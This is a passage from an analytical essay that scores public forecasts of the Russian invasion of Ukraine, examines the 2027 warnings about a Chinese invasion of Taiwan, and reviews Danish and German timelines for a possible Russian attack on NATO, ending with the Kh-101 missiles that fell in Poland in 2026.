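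One defense of the forecast is that Western help changed the result. Graubard was more surprised by the scale of American support than by the Russian army's performance, and both he and de Neufville thought American intelligence had mattered a great deal. If officials had been forecasting a war in which Ukraine fought with less help, their error was smaller than it seems. But Ukraine held Kyiv in the first days, before most of the heavier equipment had arrived, and American officials knew better than anyone what help they were planning to give.

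Forecasters who were right about whether Russia would invade were often wrong about how easily it would win, and vice versa. *Ukraine Warcasting* (2022), Scott Alexander's review of public predictions four days into the war, describes how the strategist Edward Luttwak correctly said that Russia had too few troops to conquer Ukraine easily, but wrongly concluded that it would not try. The commentators Anatoly Karlin and Richard Hanania predicted the invasion but expected weak resistance. This pattern arises because the easier a war looks, the more sense it makes to start one, so a forecaster who assumes a rational attacker will tend to be right about both questions only when the attacker is well informed.

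### What the forecasting platforms gave

Unlike the officials, people on public forecasting websites gave percentages. The largest record comes from Metaculus, which combines volunteers' estimates of the chances of future events. The table's figures come from Metaculus' *Ukraine Conflict* (2022), *Ukraine Warcasting* and Graubard's account. The last column gives each forecast's Brier score. A forecast of 50 percent always scores 0.25.

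| Date | Forecaster | Chance of invasion | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 12 December 2021 | Metaculus | 35% | 0.42 |
| 1 January 2022 | Graubard | 62% | 0.14 |
| 18 January | Metaculus | 52% | 0.23 |
| 31 January | Metaculus | 44% | 0.31 |
| 2 February | Metaculus | 49% | 0.26 |
| 12 February | Metaculus | 65% | 0.12 |
| 14 February | Manifold | 36% | 0.41 |
| 19 February | Metaculus | 75% | 0.06 |
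| 22 February | Metaculus | 89% | 0.01 |

Metaculus described its forecast as steadily increasing, but Alexander's two figures suggest a dip in late January. Graubard also lowered his estimate that month, because American and Russian diplomats were holding serious talks, then raised it to 88 percent at the start of February. The dip in Alexander's figures may partly reflect which number each writer copied, since Metaculus published both a weighted forecast and a simple median. At one point before the invasion, these were 65 and 79 percent, according to *900 forecasters on whether Russia will invade Ukraine*.

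Until early February, the crowd scored about as well as a coin toss, or worse. That comparison is harsh on its December forecast of 35 percent, because major invasions are rare and a far lower figure would have been right in an ordinary year. The volunteers were also slow to accept Washington's warnings. The day after Biden said he was convinced Russia would invade, they still gave a one in four chance that it would not do so by the end of the year.

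Manifold's forecast of an invasion barely reached 50 percent before the attack. A new market called Insight Prediction stood at 22 percent at one stage, which *Mantic Monday* called "utterly bizarre". The RAND Forecasting Initiative's *Will Russia invade Ukraine by December 31, 2022?* (2021) probably had the most careful wording. It counted an invasion only if at least 50,000 Russian troops entered Ukraine outside Crimea under their own flag, and its 174 forecasters ended at 89 percent. The questions differed in their terms and end dates, so small gaps between sites mean little.

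The same crowd did much worse at forecasting the course of the war. On the first day, Metaculus forecasters gave up to a 90 percent chance that Kyiv would fall by 1 April, which earns a Brier score of 0.81. The figure fell from 69 percent on 28 February to 14 percent by 14 March (*Mantic Monday 3/14/22*, 2022) and 2 percent a week later (*Mantic Monday 3/21/22*, 2022). The forecasters also gave a 71 percent chance that Russia would take at least three of six large cities by June. It took two, Kherson and Mariupol. De Neufville said he had mostly accepted the experts' view of the Russian army because he had no independent way to check it, and many others probably did the same. Averaging forecasts cannot remove the experts' mistake when the forecasters rely on the same few experts.

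### How much the visible build-up explains

The case partly supports the idea that warning works when preparations are visible. Moving more than 100,000 troops takes months and cannot be hidden from satellites. An army also cannot keep such a force in the field indefinitely and must eventually use it or send it home, so a forecaster watching the build-up had reason to expect an answer within weeks or months. Forecasters have no such reason when a rival is merely growing stronger.

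But the French, the Germans and most experts saw the same troops and did not expect an invasion. Ramos cites Korea in 1950, Afghanistan in 1979 and Iraq in 1990 as earlier cases in which finding troops on a border was not enough to show that an attack was imminent. Russia had also massed troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021 and then withdrawn many of them, so an analyst who forecast war that April from the troop count alone would have been wrong.

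Visible preparations showed that Russia could attack, and roughly when. To believe that it would, people needed either secret information about the plan or a theory of what Putin wanted. Graubard, who had no secret sources, put the chance of an invasion at 88 percent three weeks ahead by following the failed negotiations as well as the troops. His success shows that outsiders could predict the invasion, though he was one of many forecasters, and by the end he was spending eight or nine hours a day on the question.

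### One success at twelve weeks

The invasion warnings, though a famous success, are only modest evidence that the agencies' forecasts are reliable in general. Suppose someone thinks it equally likely that such warnings come true nine times in ten or five times in ten. After one success, the probability that the higher rate is right rises from 50 to about 64 percent. *Predicting a global catastrophe* makes the same point about the forecasting websites, that one correct prediction is not enough to establish trust in a source.

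The calculation also applies only to warnings of the same kind. In early 2022 the Americans had evidence of a Russian war plan, troops in position and a leader whose decision was weeks or days away. No such evidence exists for a war five years ahead, when the leader may not have decided anything and the army that would fight may not have been built. A correct warning at twelve weeks therefore does not test forecasting over years. *Long-Range Subjective-Probability Forecasts of Slow-Motion Variables in World Politics* (Tetlock, Karvetski and colleagues, 2023) tested expert judgment over long horizons with forecasts collected in 1988 and 1997, and the analysis was not complete until 2022 and 2023.

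The mistaken forecast about Kyiv may be more relevant to longer-range forecasts. In 2022 American analysts correctly judged Putin's intention but misjudged what his army could do, even though they had watched it assemble for months. Readiness dates, including those in the later warnings about NATO, depend on judging what an army will be able to do, and forecasters have to make that judgment about forces they cannot yet see.

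## Warnings that China could invade Taiwan by 2027

The best-known readiness date today is 2027, for a Chinese invasion of Taiwan. China claims Taiwan, a self-governing democracy off its coast, and has never ruled out taking it by force. Since 2021, American officials have made several different claims about Taiwan and 2027, which people have often confused. China had not invaded by 5 December 2026, but the main warnings could not yet be scored because 2027 had not begun.

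### Davidson's six years

On 9 March 2021 Admiral Philip Davidson, who was about to retire as head of US Indo-Pacific Command, testified before the Senate. Senator Dan Sullivan asked how China's recent actions in Hong Kong, on the Indian border and elsewhere affected Davidson's "timeline" for any conflict in the Taiwan Strait. According to the transcript published by the Senate Armed Services Committee, Davidson cited the ships, aircraft and rockets China had built and said he worried that China was bringing forward its goal of replacing American leadership, which it had set for 2050. He said Taiwan was one of China's ambitions before then, and he thought the threat was "manifest during this decade, in fact, in the next six years."

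Davidson did not mention an invasion, the year 2027 or an order from Xi Jinping. Sullivan had asked about conflict and Davidson had started with weapons, so his answer could have meant the date of a conflict, the date by which China would be ready for one, or neither. Reporters took it as the date of a conflict. The Taipei Times (2021) wrote that, according to Davidson, China could invade within six years, and Inquirer's headline, *Top US commander fears Chinese invasion of Taiwan by 2027* (2021), gave a year instead of the six-year period.

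Later accounts often present an interpretation of Davidson's warning as what he said. The American Legion's *U.S. Army Pacific plans for possibility of war over Taiwan next year* (2026) reports that he told senators China was on course to have the military capacity to seize Taiwan by 2027. That is a reasonable guess at what he meant, but he didn't say it. *Is a conflict over Taiwan drawing near?* (von Sydow, 2024), a review of ten years of forecasts, describes him as warning of an invasion attempt, although it carefully separates what China could do from what it will do.

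Davidson's six-year estimate was also rough. A few days before the hearing, he warned that the United States had only about five years left to deter China from taking Taiwan, according to the Washington Examiner's *Pacific commander warns China could move to take Taiwan* (2021). Six years from the hearing is 9 March 2027, though most people now extend the "Davidson window" to the end of that year.

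Beijing accused Davidson of exaggerating the threat to raise American defence spending. Minutes before the exchange about timelines, he had indeed told Sullivan that he needed full funding of a $4.6 billion programme for forces in the Pacific. This doesn't show that he was insincere, since a commander who believed the warning would have asked for the money too. But the warning did help to increase military funding. Defense News' *How DC became obsessed with a potential 2027 Chinese invasion of Taiwan* (2024) quotes a congressional aide who saw "a direct line" between Davidson's comments and new military financing for Taiwan.

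### The order that Burns described

General Mark Milley, then chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff, linked Davidson's comments to 2027 at a later hearing. He said they were based on a speech in which Xi had called on the People's Liberation Army (PLA), China's armed forces, to "develop capabilities to seize Taiwan and move it from 2035 to 2027". American officials had not released the speech by May 2024. A congresswoman argued with Milley over whether other witnesses had said China would invade by 2027. He said they had not, but added that intent can change quickly.

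The standard version of the warning came from CIA director William Burns, who said in a February 2023 television interview that Xi had ordered military leaders "to be ready by 2027 to invade Taiwan". Burns added that this "doesn't mean that he's decided to invade in 2027 or any other year".

Others often left out Burns's second sentence. Altman (2026), in *'Davidson Window' Admiral Hopes He Was Wrong On China's Ability*, quotes only the first, as support for Davidson. Axios' *Taiwan 2027* (2025) quotes Burns accurately on readiness, under a headline that calls the year China's "target date for potential takeover". A March editorial in the Taipei Times (2025) merged Davidson's and Burns's statements, crediting Davidson with revealing Xi's order in 2021, two years before Burns described it.

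China's published goal for 2027, the PLA's centenary, doesn't mention Taiwan. In the Pentagon's translation, it calls for the forces to speed up their "mechanization, informatization, and intelligentization", which roughly means better vehicles and weapons, better use of information and more use of AI. Domino Theory's *Is China invading Taiwan in 2027?* dates this goal to 2017, while Defense News dates it to 2020. The later date fits better with Milley's account, in which Xi brought a target forward from 2035.

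The claim that Xi ordered the PLA to be ready for Taiwan therefore rests on secret intelligence, as the claims about Putin's war plan did in 2021. Xi has denied planning an attack. According to an American official, he complained at a summit near San Francisco in November 2023 about reports of planned military action in 2027 or 2035 and said "There are no such plans". The denial is weak evidence, because a leader who was planning an attack would probably say the same. It also doesn't contradict Burns, who never said Xi had decided to attack.

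### The Pentagon report and the March 2026 assessment

The Pentagon's annual report on China's forces, published on 23 December 2025, gave the most direct official statement of the 2027 readiness date. In a passage reproduced by Small Wars Journal, Pentagon analysts wrote that the PLA was making steady progress towards its 2027 goals, which included being able to win a "strategic decisive victory" over Taiwan and to counterbalance the United States in nuclear weapons. They concluded that, by the end of 2027, Beijing expects its forces to be capable of fighting a war over Taiwan and winning it. Breaking Defense's *China military buildup leaves US increasingly vulnerable* (2025) added the necessary qualifier "if so ordered".

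Read strictly, the Pentagon's sentence describes what China expects its own forces to be able to do by that date, and China could be mistaken. Fakti, a Bulgarian news site, presented the readiness date as a deadline for a planned war, reporting that China hoped to launch a war against Taiwan and win it by the end of 2027.

In their annual threat assessment of March 2026, the US intelligence agencies judged that China's leaders did "not currently plan to execute an invasion of Taiwan in 2027" and had no "fixed timeline" for unification (Office of the Director of National Intelligence, 2026). They noted that Beijing publicly insists on unification by 2049, the centenary of the People's Republic. They also thought the PLA was probably making "steady but uneven" progress, and that Chinese officials knew an invasion would carry a high risk of failure.

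The Star's *US says mainland China not planning to attack Taiwan in 2027* (2026) treated the US assessment that China was not planning to attack in 2027 as an apparent retreat from a Pentagon projection that Beijing wanted to take the island by force as early as that year. But the Pentagon had projected China's capability, not its intent, so the two reports are consistent. Liang's *U.S. Intelligence* (2026) more accurately described the assessment as contradicting "a widespread interpretation" of Burns's remarks.

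China experts told The Washington Times (2026) that the assessment was faulty. It appeared while President Trump was playing down the danger. Reuters reported Trump's claim that Xi had promised not to attack while Trump was in office, which Beijing has never confirmed. The Prospect Foundation, a Taiwanese think tank, fairly objected that the published analysis covers only an invasion, since China could use force in other ways. Von Sydow found that everyone who had written scenarios for a war over Taiwan thought a blockade more likely than an invasion.

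The agencies were also describing plans as of March 2026. Because an invasion across the strait would take a long time to prepare, their statement is good evidence about the following months, but much weaker evidence about the end of 2027. American officials reported neither a plan to invade Taiwan in 2027 nor a decision to do so, whereas in December 2021 they had seen a Russian plan for Ukraine but no decision to use it.

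### Which of the other dates have passed

Many people offered dates of their own after Davidson's testimony. Most of the statements below come from von Sydow's review.

| Speaker | Claim | Kind of claim | Status on 5 December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chiu Kuo-cheng, Taiwan's defence minister, 2021 | China would have the capability to invade by 2025 | Readiness date | Expired; probably too early |
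| Robert O'Brien, former US national security adviser, 2021 | Invasion within two years | Event date | Expired; no invasion |
| Admiral Mike Gilday, head of the US Navy, 2022 | The window for an invasion could open as early as 2022 or 2023 | Earliest event date | Expired; no invasion, but he had only said "could" |
| Oriana Skylar Mastro, US scholar, 2022 | "100% chance of some sort of use of force" within five years | Event date | Open until 2027 |
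| General Mike Minihan, head of US Air Mobility Command, 2023 | "My gut tells me" that the United States will fight China in 2025 | Event date | Expired; wrong |
| O'Brien, 2023 | An invasion could happen within two years | Event date | Expired; no invasion, but he had only said "could" |
| Matt Pottinger, former US deputy national security adviser, 2023 | More than 50 percent chance of invasion within ten years | Event date with a probability | Open until 2033 |

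Minihan's forecast is the easiest to score because he wrote in a leaked memo that the war would happen and named the year, 2025, though he also wrote "I hope I am wrong". If his phrase "my gut tells me" means 70 percent, his Brier score is 0.49, compared with 0.0004 for someone who gave the same war a 2 percent chance (lower is better). The Pentagon immediately distanced itself from the memo, and officials began repeating that a conflict was "neither imminent nor inevitable".

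O'Brien put an invasion two years away in 2021 and again in 2023, so his date receded. Gilday's remark can't fail in the same way, because he was describing the earliest that China might act. The lack of an invasion by the end of 2023 showed only that China had not acted that early.

Chiu's readiness date is harder to judge, since no war has tested the PLA. But one American official said in 2026 that China still lacked many of the things it would need for an invasion. In March 2025 Taiwan's government named 2027 for the first time as a year in which China might invade, according to The Washington Times (2025).

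Taiwan's forecast date has moved from 2025 to 2027, but the gap between forecast and date has shrunk from four years to two, while O'Brien's gap has stayed the same. Taiwan's gap would shrink like this if the build-up was real and forecasters had expected it to finish too soon. The comparison is loose because Chiu was forecasting when China would be able to invade, while the later forecast was of an attack.

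A table like this also makes forecasters look more alarmist than they were. Von Sydow examined about twenty works published between 2013 and 2023. Hardly any gave a year, and many described war as unlikely. In 2013 Richard Bush called the use of force the least likely of the bad outcomes he considered. In 2021 Linda Jakobson thought military conflict "highly unlikely". Both have been right so far, though forecasts of peace are right in most years.

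### Culver's milestone

John Culver, who spent 35 years in US intelligence and was a leading CIA analyst of East Asia, takes 2027 seriously but does not treat it as the date of a war. Writing for the Lowy Institute, an Australian think tank, he said that American officials had come to present the year as Xi's deadline for completing the "material preparation" needed for major combat. He expected the PLA to reveal surprising new equipment over the following two years, and asked what it would still have to achieve before Xi could be satisfied that it was physically able to take Taiwan.

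The PLA holds regular air, naval and missile drills around Taiwan, but Culver noted that it had never held a realistic exercise with all the forces that a major landing or blockade would involve. If it holds one, outsiders will have trouble telling a test of the forces from the start of a war, as they did with Russian troops near Ukraine in the spring of 2021.

There is plenty of physical evidence that China is preparing for a possible invasion. *The Risks of Downplaying China's Military* (Shugart 2026) cites civilian ferries modified to launch amphibious armoured vehicles, equipment for landing forces without a normal port, dozens of hardened air bases and a rapidly growing missile force. The Prospect Foundation also cites the *Sichuan*, a new type of amphibious assault ship that the navy expects to receive in 2027. The ferries and landing equipment are especially strong evidence because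 few other campaigns would need so many of them.

Corruption investigations have slowed the PLA's preparations and reduced the commission that runs the armed forces from seven active members to two, one of them Xi. Erickson (2026), in *Latest Pentagon Report*, argues that the PLA is still moving towards a firm 2027 deadline for Taiwan despite the disruption. The purge could either lower or raise the risk of war. It probably delays readiness, but it may also remove officers who would advise against attacking.

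It is still unclear what China's military is meant to be ready to do by 2027. A senior Pentagon official told Defense News that it was hard to judge whether China was on pace, because its goals are harder to measure than a stock of weapons. Analysts could eventually count Soviet bombers and missiles, but no count can show how well China's ships, aircraft, missiles and troops would work together in a landing that the PLA has never attempted.

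### Is an invasion near?

People who think an invasion is near rely mostly on China's military build-up. They argue that few states would convert ferries, harden air bases and add missiles this quickly unless their leaders seriously expected to use them. This is a good argument that Xi wants the option to invade, but a weaker one that he will do so soon, because he would want the same forces if he planned to attack in 2035 or hoped that their existence alone would push Taiwan into negotiations. Some scholars go further and think Xi is determined to unify the country soon. Von Sydow found that experts disagreed about Chinese intentions more than about anything else.

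Sceptics reply that an invasion would do enormous harm. An analysis from the Stimson Center (2025), an American think tank, warns of nuclear escalation and of political danger to the Communist Party if a war went badly. It also says that politicians and defence leaders treat an invasion as a foregone conclusion mainly because they need a threat to justify their budgets.

The French armed forces wrongly relied on the same argument before Russia invaded Ukraine, but it is stronger in Taiwan's case. US intelligence agencies say that Chinese officials recognise how hard an invasion would be, whereas Putin seems to have expected an easy war. A landing is also harder than crossing a land border, and an invader is less able to improvise if the plan fails. But the sceptics' argument still depends on Xi's judgment staying sound and his generals telling him the truth.

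In *The Taiwan Strait is not on the verge of war*, Liu (2026) describes Chinese construction in Fujian, the province opposite Taiwan where he grew up. The authorities there are expanding an airport three kilometres from Taiwanese-held Kinmen and building high-speed railways and industrial parks. Liu doubts that a government expecting war soon would do this, but he concedes that the building boom doesn't rule out a conflict. Russia failed to protect its financial reserves before invading Ukraine, which suggests that exposed assets are weak evidence of peaceful plans. New railways would also be useful to an army.

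Both sides of the debate over the risk of invasion have commercial interests. Domino Theory cites BlackRock, an asset manager with large investments in China, which profits if clients think the risk is small. Security consultants profit from the opposite belief. One consultancy said China was most likely to invade between 2024 and 2028, but gave practically no supporting evidence.

Jessica Chen Weiss, whom Domino Theory quotes, argues that Xi may prefer to wait because he expects China's military prospects to improve, but could still order an attack if he thought China was about to lose Taiwan. In 2016, Scott Kastner similarly rated the overall risk as low and treated future Chinese pessimism about unification as the decisive factor. Moltke, by contrast, wanted war in 1914 because he expected Germany's position to worsen. If Xi expects China's position to improve, completing his forces in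 2027 would give him the option to attack but no urgent reason to do so. On this view, evidence that Beijing had given up on unification without war would be a better warning sign than the PLA's centenary.

If Washington arms Taiwan quickly because of the 2027 date, and Beijing reads this as support for independence, the warning could provoke the attack it was meant to prevent. But China would lose less by attacking an undefended Taiwan. The evidence doesn't show which effect is larger.

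### What experts' percentages imply

Von Sydow reports two surveys of American experts. In 2022 the Center for Strategic and International Studies, a Washington think tank, surveyed 64 China specialists, and 9 percent believed that China would try to unify with Taiwan by coercion or force by 2027. Fifty-two percent thought China was "likely" or "very likely" to use force short of an invasion within ten years, and 8 percent said the same of an invasion.

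These figures are shares of experts, so the 8 percent is not an estimated probability of invasion. Domino Theory gives a different time horizon for the survey, reporting that five experts expected an invasion within fifteen years. Five is 8 percent of 64, so the two accounts probably describe the same answer and one has the wrong number of years. About three quarters of the experts said China would invade immediately if Taiwan declared independence.

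In a 2023 survey of more than 350 international relations scholars, the median estimate was a 10 to 19 percent chance that China would use force against Taiwan within a year. China did not, which gives that forecast a Brier score of between 0.01 and about 0.04.

That is a low penalty, but the forecast looks high if the same probability is applied to later years. A 10 percent chance each year gives a 65 percent chance of at least one use of force in ten years, and a 19 percent chance each year gives 88 percent. The scholars may not have meant this, since they were asked about only one year. Three years of peace are also too few to show that they were wrong. If the yearly chance were 10 percent, three years would pass without a use of force 73 percent of the time, and even at 19 percent they would do so 53 percent of the time.

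Pottinger's forecast is stronger than it first sounds because it concerns a full invasion. If the danger is spread evenly, a 50 percent chance over ten years is about 6.7 percent a year. There would then be about an 81 percent chance of three years without an invasion, so he has lost little credibility so far. Mastro took a much bigger risk, because her "100%" will get the worst possible score, 1, if 2027 ends without any use of force. Her phrase "some sort of use of force" is so broad that people may disagree about whether a minor clash at sea counts.

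These surveys all predate the purges of the last few years. Von Sydow found no public study that estimated the probability of an invasion with a statistical model, and almost no scholarly work that tried to predict the year of one. He concluded that experts agreed China could credibly start a war, but did not agree that it would.

### The officials' view in late 2026

In October 2026 current and former American officials said that an invasion before 2028 was increasingly unlikely, according to The Straits Times' *US sees Chinese invasion of Taiwan unlikely in 2027 despite 2027 timeline* (2026). Their main reasons were that the anti-corruption campaign had delayed the PLA and that Beijing wanted to see the result of Taiwan's January 2028 election, which some Chinese officials hoped would bring in a friendlier government. Xi had not withdrawn his instruction to be ready by 2027.

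The same people said that Beijing might look more to force from 2028 on if the ruling Democratic Progressive Party won a fourth term, especially under President Lai Ching-te. One official expected 2028 to become "pretty sporty". The predicted danger has therefore moved again and, much like O'Brien's, is still a year or two away. But this new date has a stated reason and depends on a condition, and the election will show whether that condition has been met. The forecast will still be hard to score, because "might look more to force" is compatible with almost anything China does.

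US commanders continued to use 2027 for their own planning. On 27 October General Ronald Clark, who heads the US Army in the Pacific and had helped to prepare Davidson's testimony, said the Davidson window was "still valid". He described it as a deadline for American forces, saying "we need to be ready by this date". According to *Could China Invade Taiwan In 2027?* (2026), he explained that the year was not a forecast of when fighting might begin. Clark's use of 2027 is much more like Britain's 1939 target than a prediction about China. His army has been moving troops and supplies on to the island chains nearest China to meet the deadline.

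In a podcast in November, Davidson said of his 2021 testimony, "I'm hoping to be wrong," according to Altman, because that would mean that the steps he and others recommended had worked and there had been no war. He pointed to American missile deployments in the Philippines and Japan's higher defence spending. Deterrence may well have helped, but his remark confuses forecasting that China would be *able* to take Taiwan with forecasting a war. Peace would disprove only a forecast of war, which his defenders have spent years saying he did not make.

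No outcome would count against his advice either, because he could treat a war as confirming his warning and peace as showing that his remedy worked. Abbot Smith had noticed this problem in 1969 with estimates that lead governments to prevent the events they predict. Showing that deterrence worked would require evidence that Xi had wanted to attack and decided not to, and nobody has published any.

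On 5 December Admiral Sam Paparo, who now holds Davidson's old command, said he had always avoided treating 2027 as "a sell by or a go by date". *China's Confidence It Can Take Taiwan Is Growing* (Altman 2026) also quotes him as saying that "the hour does grow nigh". He listed China's additions over eighteen months, including more than 30 warships, 200 fighters and more than 800 ballistic missiles.

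Paparo called China's training in 2026 the largest ever and said the previous record was set in 2025. But one of the American officials who spoke in October had said that China's exercises were smaller and less threatening in 2025 than in previous years, recovered only a little in 2026, and left Chinese officers dissatisfied with their readiness. Paparo and the official may have been counting different exercises. If not, senior Americans with access to the same intelligence disagree, weeks before 2027, about whether the PLA is on schedule.

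Paparo doubted that it would ever be clear whether the PLA had become ready on schedule. He said China had always kept some forces ready for a war it felt compelled to fight, and was now preparing for one it could choose to fight. He expected any announcement that the PLA was ready to attack Taiwan to be "more or less a political declaration".

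## Warnings that Russia could attack NATO between 2026 and 2030

Denmark counts its best-known dates for a Russian war with NATO from the end of the fighting in Ukraine. The fighting was still going on in early December 2026, so those dates were still moving later, unlike the fixed 2027 date for Taiwan.

### A clock that has not started

On 9 February 2025 the Danish Defence Intelligence Service estimated how long Russia would need to prepare for wars of three sizes. It attached three conditions: the war in Ukraine ends or freezes, Russia's conventional forces keep growing while the West fails to build up its own as fast, and Moscow concludes that the United States cannot or will not support the European members of NATO.

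If all three conditions hold, Russia would be ready for a local war about six months after the fighting stops, a regional war around the Baltic after two years and a large-scale war in Europe after five.

| If the fighting stopped on | Local war | Regional war | Large-scale war |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 February 2025 | August 2025 | February 2027 | February 2030 |
| 5 December 2026 | June 2027 | December 2028 | December 2031 |
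| 31 December 2027 | Mid-2028 | End of 2029 | End of 2032 |

European Pravda's headline left out the conditions on the five-year period. A reader who did the same with the two-year period would expect Russia to be ready for a regional war by February 2027. Under the Danes' conditions, the earliest date had already moved to the end of 2028.

In September 2026 the Danish service wrote that its timeframes "remain valid". It meant the lengths of time, which had not started to run because the war was continuing. The forecast dates move one day later for each day the war goes on because the service designed them that way, not because it kept postponing them after they failed.

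The estimated periods stayed at two and five years for nineteen months. If Russia's forces had grown stronger overall in that time, they should have needed less time to get ready once the fighting stopped, and more if the war had worn them down. The unchanged figures imply either that gains and losses roughly cancelled out or that the estimate was too coarse to reflect the difference. The second seems more likely because the numbers are so round.

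The other two conditions are harder to check than a ceasefire. One requires comparing the speed of Russian and Western rearmament over several years, and the result would depend on whether one counted money, shells or trained brigades. The condition about the United States depends on what Russian leaders believe, so what looks like an estimate of military strength also includes a judgment about their thinking. An American election could change whether a Russian army of the same size counts as ready from one year to the next.

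Some Danish forecasts from the same period are easier to score. The Danish Defence Intelligence Service's *Intelligence Outlook 2025* (2025), which used information up to 2 December 2025, said the war would "likely continue to tie up Russian resources through 2026". With less than four weeks of the year left, that was almost certain to be right. The report also described a worst case in which, within a few years, Russia would be prepared for a regional war around the Baltic and China for one in the Taiwan Strait. This estimate concerns readiness and does not mean that the Danes expected two wars. It fits the two-year period if the fighting in Ukraine ends soon.

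### Germany's 2029

In January 2024 Boris Pistorius, Germany's defence minister, told the newspaper *Tagesspiegel* that German experts expected a period of five to eight years in which a Russian attack on a NATO country might become possible. That June he told the Bundestag that Germany had to be *kriegstüchtig*, or fit for war, by 2029.

Counting five to eight years from early 2024 gives 2029 to 2032, so Pistorius probably took the earliest year, as Paul Nitze's group had done with 1954. Preparing for the earliest year is sensible for a minister who has to order tanks. But people who hear only "2029" may think it was the experts' best guess, when the experts apparently meant it as the start of a period of possible danger.

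The statement in the Bundestag set a deadline for Germany's own forces, as Britain's 1939 target had for British forces, and Germany can miss it whatever Russia does. Military and intelligence officials made the claims about Russia. In October 2024 Bruno Kahl, then head of the foreign intelligence service, told a parliamentary hearing that Russian forces would probably have the people and equipment to attack NATO by the end of the decade at the latest. In mid-2025 General Carsten Breuer, Germany's most senior officer, told the BBC that analysts thought an attack might come in 2029. He added that an earlier attack could not be ruled out.

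Breuer said Russia was producing about 1,500 main battle tanks a year and sending some of them to storage and to new units facing the West, not to Ukraine. If so, Russia is already preparing while it fights in Ukraine, and it makes sense for the German forecast to name a fixed year. The Danish forecast instead counts from the end of the fighting, which treats the war as the main constraint on Russia.

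The two dates may be closer than they look. If the fighting had stopped on 5 December 2026, the Danish date for a regional war would have fallen just before 2029, though the date for a large war would have been almost three years later. Each further month of war widens the gap. In September 2026 the Danes described Russia as taking heavy losses for marginal gains, with an economy "on the brink of a major crisis", which gives some reason to doubt that a date fixed in 2024 still holds. In December 2025, however, they had expected Russia's arms industry to outproduce Europe's for some years.

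It is too early to judge the forecasts for 2029. Kahl's successor, Martin Jäger, told the same parliamentary committee in October 2025 that Germany must not sit back and assume that an attack would come in 2029 at the earliest. Officials name a year by which Russia could be ready to attack in order to speed up preparations, but this can do harm because some people take it to mean they are safe until then.

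### From a recovered Russia to a cornered one

The American reports in August 2026 that Russia might launch a limited attack within the next few years concerned a different danger. According to a CNN report carried by CP24, US and NATO officials thought Putin might escalate against the alliance if he could not find a face-saving way out of the war in Ukraine. One of CNN's three sources thought the Baltic states or Poland were the most likely targets. CBS News' *U.S. intelligence agencies warn Putin could test NATO by authorizing provocative actions* gave a milder warning that Russia could be increasingly willing to authorise provocations on NATO territory.

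The officials described an attack intended to test the alliance's unity and its commitment to Article 5, the treaty clause under which an attack on one member counts as an attack on all. The attack might be too small to bring an allied response. CNN also reported that the United States had used nearly 80 percent of its THAAD missile interceptors and about half of its Patriot interceptors in its war with Iran. This bears on the third Danish condition because Russia might conclude that the United States could not help Europe much even if it wanted to.

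Three weeks later, a senior EU official contradicted the more alarming version. She said European services saw no assessment of any attack "being under preparation now", according to *No signs Russia prepping military attack on NATO countries, says EU official* (2026), an AFP report of 27 August in The Straits Times. American media had just reported that CIA director John Ratcliffe had gone to Moscow and tried to dissuade Russia from striking the alliance. The Kremlin called the reports of possible preparations "scare stories".

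The absence of preparations in August is consistent with a forecast that Putin might choose to attack within a few years. But the official also said that European services in general did not see "any risk" of a Russian attack on European countries. That is hard to reconcile with the American reports, and the Danish intelligence service published a different view four weeks later. She may have been speaking imprecisely, or the other services may have disagreed with the Danish one. Ratcliffe's warning may also have helped to prevent an attack.

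The Danish Defence Intelligence Service based its September judgment on Russia's weakness. It thought Russia was under more pressure than at any other point in the war, and called a limited attack on NATO "a desperate move" that would aim to draw European resources away from Ukraine and divide the alliance. In the 2025 timeline, by contrast, the danger grows after the war as Russia recovers. A planner relying on that timeline would have underestimated the risk in 2026, because the newer warning applies while the war continues and before Russia is ready for anything bigger.

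The Danes also wrote that Russia expects Europe to develop an independent military capability that poses a growing threat to Russia by 2030, and that Putin therefore sees the coming years as a window of opportunity. Moltke reasoned the same way about Russia in 1914. If Europe does rearm as fast as Moscow expects, the second condition of the older timeline fails and its five-year path to a large war no longer applies, but the same rearmament gives Putin a reason to act sooner.

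How much warning NATO would get depends on the kind of attack.

| Form of attack | Preparation, according to the Danes | Their judgment |
|---|---|---|
| A few long-range strikes, or Ukrainian-made drones that Russia launches to hide its role | None mentioned | Low but growing risk, possibly within months |
| A small force, perhaps without insignia, crossing the border | Probably several months of build-up nearby, difficult to hide | Low but growing risk |
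| Invasion | At least six months | Highly unlikely, but they could not rule it out |

The EU official's reassurance is therefore fairly reliable for an invasion but not for a missile strike. American agencies publicly warned of the invasion of Ukraine twelve weeks ahead because Russia first had to assemble a huge force. Russia already fires dozens of cruise missiles at western Ukraine in a night, and satellite images could not show in advance that one of them was aimed at Poland.

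The Danes did not say what percentage they meant by "low". If the risk was 5 percent for the following six months and stayed the same for each six months after that, the chance of at least one limited attack by the end of 2030 would be about 35 percent. A reader who took the warning to mean that an attack was unlikely that winter would be right, but could still be badly unprepared for the rest of the decade. The 5 percent figure is invented, however, and at 1 percent the chance by the end of 2030 would be about 8 percent.

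### Four missiles in Polish fields

A Russian missile had already exploded in Poland by the time the Danes published. At 3:40 a.m. on 30 July 2026, during a Russian air attack on Ukraine, Polish radar picked up an object that soon vanished. Police found a crater about ten metres wide in farmland near Tarnawa-Kolonia, just over 100 kilometres from the Ukrainian border and about two kilometres from the nearest homes. The Jerusalem Post's *Russian missile enters Polish, NATO, airspace during Ukraine strikes*, a Reuters report, quotes Prime Minister Donald Tusk as saying there was "no reason to think the target was Poland". He added that Ukrainian pilots had tried to shoot down missiles approaching the border.

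Lrytas' *Lenkija* (2026) reports that Poland's deputy defence minister, Cezary Tomczyk, confirmed the missile was a Kh-101, a cruise missile that can also carry a nuclear warhead. He also confirmed that it had exploded when it hit the ground. Polish prosecutors found that it had carried a "large" quantity of explosives, according to 15min's *Prokuratūra*. On 12 August NATO (2026) discussed the case together with events in Romania and called them airspace violations.

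On the morning of 20 November three more objects came down in south-eastern Poland during another heavy attack on Ukraine. Officials first counted two missiles and probably a drone, as did several early wire reports, but prosecutors established that all three were Kh-101 missiles. Notes From Poland's *Poland confirms three objects that struck its territory were all Russian missiles* (2026) reports that, on preliminary evidence, a plant at Dubna near Moscow had made them within the previous two months. The missiles spent about three minutes in Polish airspace, and two Swedish fighters on a NATO patrol tried to intercept them. Nobody was hurt.

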